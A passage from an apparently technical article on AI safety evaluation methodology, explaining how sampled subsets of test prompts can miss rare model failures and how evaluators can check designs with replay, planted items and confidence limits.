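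The decision to stop can also bias the estimate. Suppose an evaluator draws prompts at random until one produces a failure, then divides one failure by the number of runs. At a true rate of 0.04 percent, the estimate averages 0.31 percent, nearly eight times too high, because searches that happen to find a failure early produce very large estimates. Stopping at the first failure is sensible for an evaluator who only wants an example, but one who also wants a rate should fix the number of runs in advance or use an estimator designed for the stopping rule.

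## Checking a subset and reporting what it cannot show

After choosing a design, an evaluator still has to estimate how many failures the subset will lose. Studies of shortened benchmarks rarely help, because most measure how well a subset reproduces an average score or a ranking.

### What studies of shortened benchmarks measure

Ling and colleagues survey methods for shortening evaluations and sort their outputs into scores, rankings, decisions and intervals, with no category for keeping rare failures. They label six methods as concerned with safety, but four of those mainly reduce the grading done by people or judge models, not the number of runs of the model under test.

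In *MINCE*, Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026) studied how many items a subset needs rather than which ones. They took seven models' complete results, drew 10,000 random subsets of each candidate size, and for each subset recorded the largest gap between subset accuracy and full accuracy among the seven models. They stopped enlarging the subset once another increase reduced the 95th percentile of this gap by less than one percentage point. This cut MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, from 14,042 questions to 1,500.

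At the chosen sizes, random subsets did about as well as subsets stratified by category or spread over clusters of embeddings. The average gap on MMLU was 0.85 points for all three methods. This fits the variance formulas given earlier, but 0.85 points is about 20 times the failure rate in the running example. If a model failed on a single MMLU question, 89 percent of the subsets would omit that question. Even the average can be inaccurate for a model outside the original seven. A compressed version of Phi-4-mini scored 62.35 percent on a full instruction-following benchmark and 54.18 percent on the subset.

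The "long tail" that Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) study in *Random Is Almost Enough?* consists of unlucky subsets, not rare failures. They found that most random subsets estimate models' scores well, but a few are badly off. Their method, BestRand, draws many candidate subsets, looks up how a few "probe" models scored on each, and keeps the candidate whose average is closest to that of a larger pool. At a retention rate of 5 percent, BestRand reduced the average error on 44 text benchmarks from 4.60 to 3.92 points.

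Choosing the subset that best estimates the failure rate can leave out rare failures. In the running example, a subset with none of the four failing prompts underestimates the rate by 0.04 percentage points, while a subset with one of them overestimates it by 0.16 percentage points. If the probe models fail on exactly those four prompts and the pool is the full set, BestRand would keep a subset with no failing prompts whenever the candidates included one. With ten candidates, that would happen in all but about one in 20 million searches.

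Two studies of safety benchmarks use *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. It models the probability that a model with ability θ responds safely to an item as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The information that the item gives about θ is

I = a²P(1 − P).

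An item gives the most information when the model is equally likely to pass or fail it. An item that the model passes with probability 0.999 gives about 1/250 as much information as one it passes half the time, if both have the same discrimination parameter a. A selector that ranks items by information therefore puts the items the model rarely fails near the bottom.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied this to six benchmarks, including the 5,694 AIRBench prompts that Broadwater and Broadwater searched for hidden failures. Six prompts, chosen separately for each model, were enough to reach a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full benchmark. But six prompts can include at most six of the 1,554 on which Qwen failed in that search.

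Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random sampling did at least as well on five of the eight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that reproducing a full score with fewer items is no evidence that the benchmark predicts how safely a model behaves in use. Items that separate today's models may also be of little use for evaluating later ones.

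Both studies discard items on which all the models agree, the first when building fixed subsets and the second throughout. (Spagliardi and colleagues set a variance cutoff of 0.01, but with at most 82 models, a single differing result exceeds it.) Items with unanimous results cannot affect a ranking, but one that every model fails may be the most important in a safety evaluation, and one that every earlier model passed may be the first that a new model fails.

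*SafetyFlow* (2025) also concerns scores. It reports that small versions of a safety benchmark exaggerated the differences between four models and gave unstable results.

### A test on 120 agent episodes

Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026), in *MemRiskBench*, come closer to measuring what a subset loses. Their benchmark tests agents that store information from one session to the next. It has 24 scripted episodes for each of five risks:

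- relying on a stored fact that is out of date;
- choosing wrongly between conflicting facts;
- revealing one user's information to another;
- using information after someone has revoked it;
- forgetting a restriction, such as an instruction not to send something.

Five small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) ran all 120 episodes. Jiang and colleagues then compared ways of choosing 24 of the episodes (20 percent). The table gives averages. For methods that involve chance, it also gives the range that covers 95 percent of 1,000 repeated draws.

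| Method | Failure coverage | Risk types covered | High-risk models detected | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.201 (0.15 to 0.25) | 0.942 (0.80 to 1.00) | 0.600 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.733 (−0.05 to 0.97) |
| Stratified by risk type | 0.178 (0.13 to 0.22) | 1.000 | 0.345 (0.00 to 0.50) | 0.698 (−0.21 to 0.97) |
| Clustering on all features | 0.289 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.962 (0.82 to 0.97) |
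| Most disagreement between models | 0.289 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| Clustering on trace features | 0.316 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| Jiang and colleagues' selector | 0.316 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 |

The stratified subsets always contained every type of risk, yet they did worse than random ones on the other three measures. This suggests that a subset can cover a category but miss its failures. It is only weak evidence that stratification does harm, which the theory gives no reason to expect. The 24 places in a subset cannot be divided equally among five types. If the code took four episodes of each type, the stratified subsets had only 20 episodes, which would explain part of the difference.

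The ranges are wide because results vary from draw to draw. Over 1,000 draws, the gap between 0.345 and 0.600 is too large to be due to chance, but it describes only these five models on these 120 episodes. The ranges also do not include uncertainty about how other models would behave.

Jiang and colleagues label the two models with the lowest pass rates out of five "high-risk", so two models would get the label even if all five were nearly perfect. By the paper's pass counts, the second-worst model passed 78 episodes and the third-worst passed 81, a difference equivalent to 0.6 of an episode in a subset of 24. If the measure is the share of the two high-risk models that a subset also ranks in its bottom two, picking two models at random would score 0.4 on average, slightly more than the stratified subsets did.

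The paper does not define failure coverage, but it probably means the share of all failures that the subset keeps. That fits the result for random subsets, since a 20 percent sample should keep 20 percent of the failures. If so, even the best methods lost more than two thirds of the failures. They kept more than a random subset by choosing episodes that several models failed, which makes the subset's raw failure rate too high. Weights cannot correct this, because the selector includes each episode with probability 0 or 1.

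The selector's perfect scores are also less impressive than they look. It adds episodes one at a time to maximise the sum of rank correlation, risk coverage and high-risk detection, and Jiang and colleagues then judge it mainly on those same quantities, with the same five models. A simpler method, clustering on trace features, matched it on every measure. (The text says that this method lost half the high-risk models, but in the table that result belongs to clustering on all features.)

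Jiang and colleagues also ran the selector without Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest and weakest model. The selector filled 20 of the 24 places with episodes about conflicting facts. Since the subset covered all five risks, exactly one of the other four episodes must have been about revealing another user's information. Qwen2.5-1.5B had failed 23 of the 24 episodes of that kind, although the default scoring also counts a refusal as a failure. It averaged 0.812 on the subset and 0.775 on the full benchmark, so the subset overstated its performance.

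The benchmark also provides little evidence about rare failures. By the paper's pass counts, the models failed between 26 and 41 percent of the episodes, so nearly any 24 episodes would include several failures by each model. An evaluator concerned about four failing prompts in 10,000 has to test directly whether the design keeps such failures.

### Replaying the design on earlier models

If an earlier model has run on the full evaluation set, the evaluator can replay the sampling design on its stored results:

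1. Mark every item on which the earlier model failed.
2. Run the selection code from start to finish with a new random seed, including any step that merges cells or trims the subset.
3. Count the marked items in the subset and record the subset's size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 1,000 subsets.

This requires no new responses. Das and colleagues chose their subset sizes in nearly the same way, but recorded errors in accuracy instead of counting failures.

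Suppose an earlier model failed on 12 of 10,000 prompts. A random 5 percent subset would contain 0.6 of these failures on average, and at least one of them 46 percent of the time. By drawing 1,000 subsets with a given design, the evaluator can estimate how often that design includes at least one failure, to within about three percentage points. A result of 48 percent would suggest that the design does no better than random sampling, while 80 percent would show that it favours the regions where this model's failures lie.

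If the design is simple, the evaluator can calculate the answer from the inclusion probabilities. Replay is more useful when the design is complicated or the code may contain a mistake. Ling and colleagues note in their survey that each replay of a staged search may use only the results that would have been available by that point in the search.

The replay must also use a model that was not used to build the design. If the evaluator chose the components or trained a risk score on a model's failures, the design will keep many of those failures. Ling and colleagues distinguish between holding out single models, whole model families and later releases. Holding out later releases, as the earlier check on components did, is the most realistic option for an evaluator who expects to test future models.

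The average over 1,000 draws describes the sampling method, not the single subset an evaluator might draw and reuse for years, so the evaluator should also count how many known failures that subset contains. The evaluator may redraw until the subset includes them, but those failures then no longer provide an independent test, and redrawing changes every item's inclusion probability.

Replays show that no retention rate is safe for all benchmarks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public records of agents to see when a partial run would support the same comparison between two agents as the full one. Huang counted a partial run as sufficient if it met three conditions:

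- It reached a wrong conclusion in at most 5 percent of cases, whether the full benchmark favoured the agent or not.
- It drew a conclusion before covering all the required groups of tasks in at most 5 percent of cases.
- It left at most 25 percent of comparisons undecided.

Deciding only which agent was better took 15 percent of the tasks on AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, and 25 percent on tau-bench, where they use tools while talking with users. It took 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and on the related SWE-bench Lite even 95 percent was not enough under the main rule. The third condition matters because a method can make few errors by deciding only the easy cases.

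Huang stresses that such results describe the completed records, not future performance. The same limit applies to failures. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study of agents that break policies when they use tools, notes that tasks chosen because cheaper models fail them may not be difficult for a frontier model. Replay can therefore reveal a design that loses the old failures, but a good result does not guarantee that the design keeps new ones. Stored results with one response per prompt also miss most prompts that fail only occasionally.

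### Planting failing items

If earlier models had no recorded failures of the kind that worries the evaluator, the evaluator can write some failing items and check whether the design selects them.

Software developers use a similar technique called *mutation testing*, in which they put deliberate faults into a program and count how many its tests catch. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests on real bugs in Python programs and recommends mutation testing because test suites that covered similar amounts of code differed greatly in the faults they found. *RACC* (2026) applies a related idea to safety prompts. Its experiments replace some prompts in a fixed-size test suite with harmless ones or with jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). A good measure of coverage should rise with the jailbreaks but not with the harmless prompts.

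An evaluator could test a sampling design by adding 20 planted prompts to the 10,000 before computing embeddings, components and bins, then drawing 1,000 subsets. At a retention rate of 5 percent, each planted prompt should appear in about 50 subsets, give or take 14. A prompt that appears 400 times probably lies in a sparse cell or a region the design oversamples, while one that appears five times probably shares a crowded cell in a trimmed subset. The test needs no model responses because it checks only which prompts enter the subset.

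The choice of planted prompts largely determines the result. If all 20 are bizarre, a design that favours unusual inputs will appear to work well. Some should be ordinary prompts with one important detail changed, like the two folder-deletion tasks that differ only in whether the user has given approval. If the design often selects the bizarre prompts but rarely the ordinary-looking ones, its success depends on failures being unusual. Twenty versions of one request are also a poor test, because they may form their own cluster and provide little evidence about other failures.

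The evaluator can also test the grading by planting 50 known failures among the responses that the judge model grades. If the judge flags 40, it catches about 80 percent of such failures, though with so few examples the true figure could be anywhere from 66 to 90 percent.

The evaluator must remove planted items before estimating a failure rate. If all 20 fail, leaving them in raises the estimated rate in the running example from 0.04 to 0.24 percent.

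### Harm categories and a fair comparison

A good overall result can hide a category in which the subset loses almost all the failures. Suppose an earlier model failed on 40 prompts, 36 about fraud and 4 about cyberattacks. A random 5 percent subset has an 87 percent chance of including at least one of the 40, but only a 19 percent chance of including at least one about cyberattacks. The evaluator should therefore repeat the replay and the planting test for each category of harm.

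A useful check before looking at failures is whether each category has enough items in the subset. Huang requires every group of tasks to appear roughly in proportion to its size, rounded down, with a minimum of one. In a subset of 500 from 10,000 prompts, a category of 50 would need at least two. Simple random sampling would miss such a category entirely about 8 percent of the time. But two prompts are very few for judging a category, and the stratified subsets in *MemRiskBench* show that including every category guarantees little.

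The last check compares the design with simple random sampling. The random subsets must have as many items as the design actually selected, which can be far more than the evaluator requested when PCA-QS rounds up in sparse cells. For each of the 1,000 replays, the evaluator can draw a random subset of the same size and count its failures. Everything else should be the same, including the number of responses per prompt, the judge and the model's settings.

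Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made this kind of comparison for scores. They drew 100 random sets of each size, with the same number of items from each benchmark as their chosen tests, and converted the results to full scores by the same method. They found that the advantage of careful selection shrank as the tests grew longer. If a design keeps no more failures than random subsets of equal size, the evaluator may as well use the random subsets, which are easier to explain and analyse.

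### What a subset without failures allows

Suppose the evaluator has made these checks, runs 500 of the 10,000 prompts and finds no failures. The estimated failure rate is zero, but the full set may still contain failing prompts. By the hypergeometric formula given earlier, a simple random subset of 500 would miss all the failing prompts 5.1 percent of the time if there were 58, and 4.8 percent if there were 59. At 95 percent confidence, the clean result therefore rules out 59 or more failing prompts but not 58, which is 0.58 percent of the set. This limit is the same if the evaluator takes 5 percent of each of ten quantile bins. The "rule of three", a common shortcut that divides 3 by the number of runs, gives nearly the same limit, 0.6 percent.

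The table gives the limit for other numbers of runs.

| Prompts run without a failure, out of 10,000 | Failing prompts still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 500 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 28 |
| 2,000 | 13 |
| 5,000 | 4 |
| 9,000 | 1 |

The confidence level describes the procedure. If 59 prompts would fail, fewer than 5 percent of subsets would be clean. The probability that 58 or fewer prompts would fail also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand, so it need not be 95 percent. Suppose the evaluator thinks the set is equally likely to contain no failing prompts or four. A clean subset is certain in the first case and has an 81 percent chance in the second, so seeing one raises the probability of no failing prompts only from 50 to 55 percent.

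The limit is much weaker for a single category. If a category has 500 prompts and the subset includes 25 of them, finding no failures in those 25 is compatible with 55 failing prompts, or 11 percent of the category. An evaluator who reports only the overall limit of 0.58 percent could give readers far too much confidence about that category.

The limit also assumes that a failing prompt fails every time and that the judge detects the failure. If each failing prompt fails in one response out of ten and the evaluator runs it once, finding no failures in a subset of 500 is compatible with almost 600 such prompts. If prompts fail every time but the judge misses a fifth of the failures, the limit rises from 58 to just over 70.

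When groups of prompts have different chances of being included, each group needs its own limit on the number of failures. In the earlier take-all design, the evaluator runs all 200 outer prompts and 300 of the 9,800 inner prompts. If none fails, the outer group contains no prompts that fail every time, but the inner group could contain up to 95. No such limit can be calculated for a subset chosen by hand or by a fixed rule, because chance played no part in which prompts were left out.

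### What to report

Huang recommends that reports on partial evaluations state how the evaluator selected the tasks, which groups the subset had to cover, how the evaluator reached a decision, how large a difference counted, and how many comparisons could remain undecided. A safety evaluator who uses a subset should also report the following:

- the size of the full set, the number of items actually run and the number of responses to each;
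- the features, bins and allocation rule, with the lowest and highest inclusion probabilities;
- any items that the evaluator included deliberately, listed separately from the random draw;
- the number of failures in each category and the upper limit for that category, even if the number is zero;
- the results of the replay and planting tests, next to those for random subsets of the same size;
- the share of known failures that the judge missed.

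A suitable summary might read: "We drew 500 of the 10,000 prompts at random, ran each once, and found no failures. At 95 percent confidence, at most 58 of the 10,000 would fail every time they were run." This is much more informative than reporting a failure rate of 0 percent.

Results from a subset chosen to contain many failures also need a clear label. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, automatic checks on an agent's actions improved its performance by 12.4 percentage points on the full set of 50 airline tasks. In the same run, the improvement was 30.0 points on eight tasks chosen to bring out the failures that the checks prevent. The paper reports the smaller figure as the main result and the larger as an upper bound.

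### When to run the full set

The evaluator can decide how many prompts to run by first setting the largest acceptable number of failing prompts. To rule out more than ten in a set of 10,000, the evaluator needs to run about 2,400 randomly chosen prompts without a failure. Ruling out even one takes 9,500, so it makes more sense to run the remaining 500 as well.

The full set is also the better choice when it is small. A 20 percent subset of *MemRiskBench* saves only 96 episodes per model. The case for a full run is stronger if a new model differs greatly from those used to check the design, or if the replay results vary widely across earlier models. When only one part of the evaluation is a concern, such as a small category with severe consequences, the evaluator can run all of that part and sample the rest.

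During development, an evaluator may test a new version of the model every week, and running the full set each time could be too expensive. Ling and colleagues see subsets as useful for this repeated testing, with full runs for formal results. Changing the subset each time raises the chance of catching a persistent failure. Suppose the same four of 10,000 prompts fail in every version. If the evaluator reuses one random subset of 500, the chance of ever catching the failure stays at 18.6 percent. With a new random subset for each version, the chance reaches 98 percent after 20 versions. If the evaluator divides the prompts into 20 separate subsets and uses them in turn, the failure is certain to appear by the twentieth version.

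However, scores from different subsets are harder to compare. Keeping 250 prompts the same and changing the other 250 reduces this problem, but a full pass through the remaining 9,750 prompts then takes 39 versions. The rotation may also miss a failure that first appears in the final version, so the version the developer intends to release still needs a full run if a single failure could change the decision.
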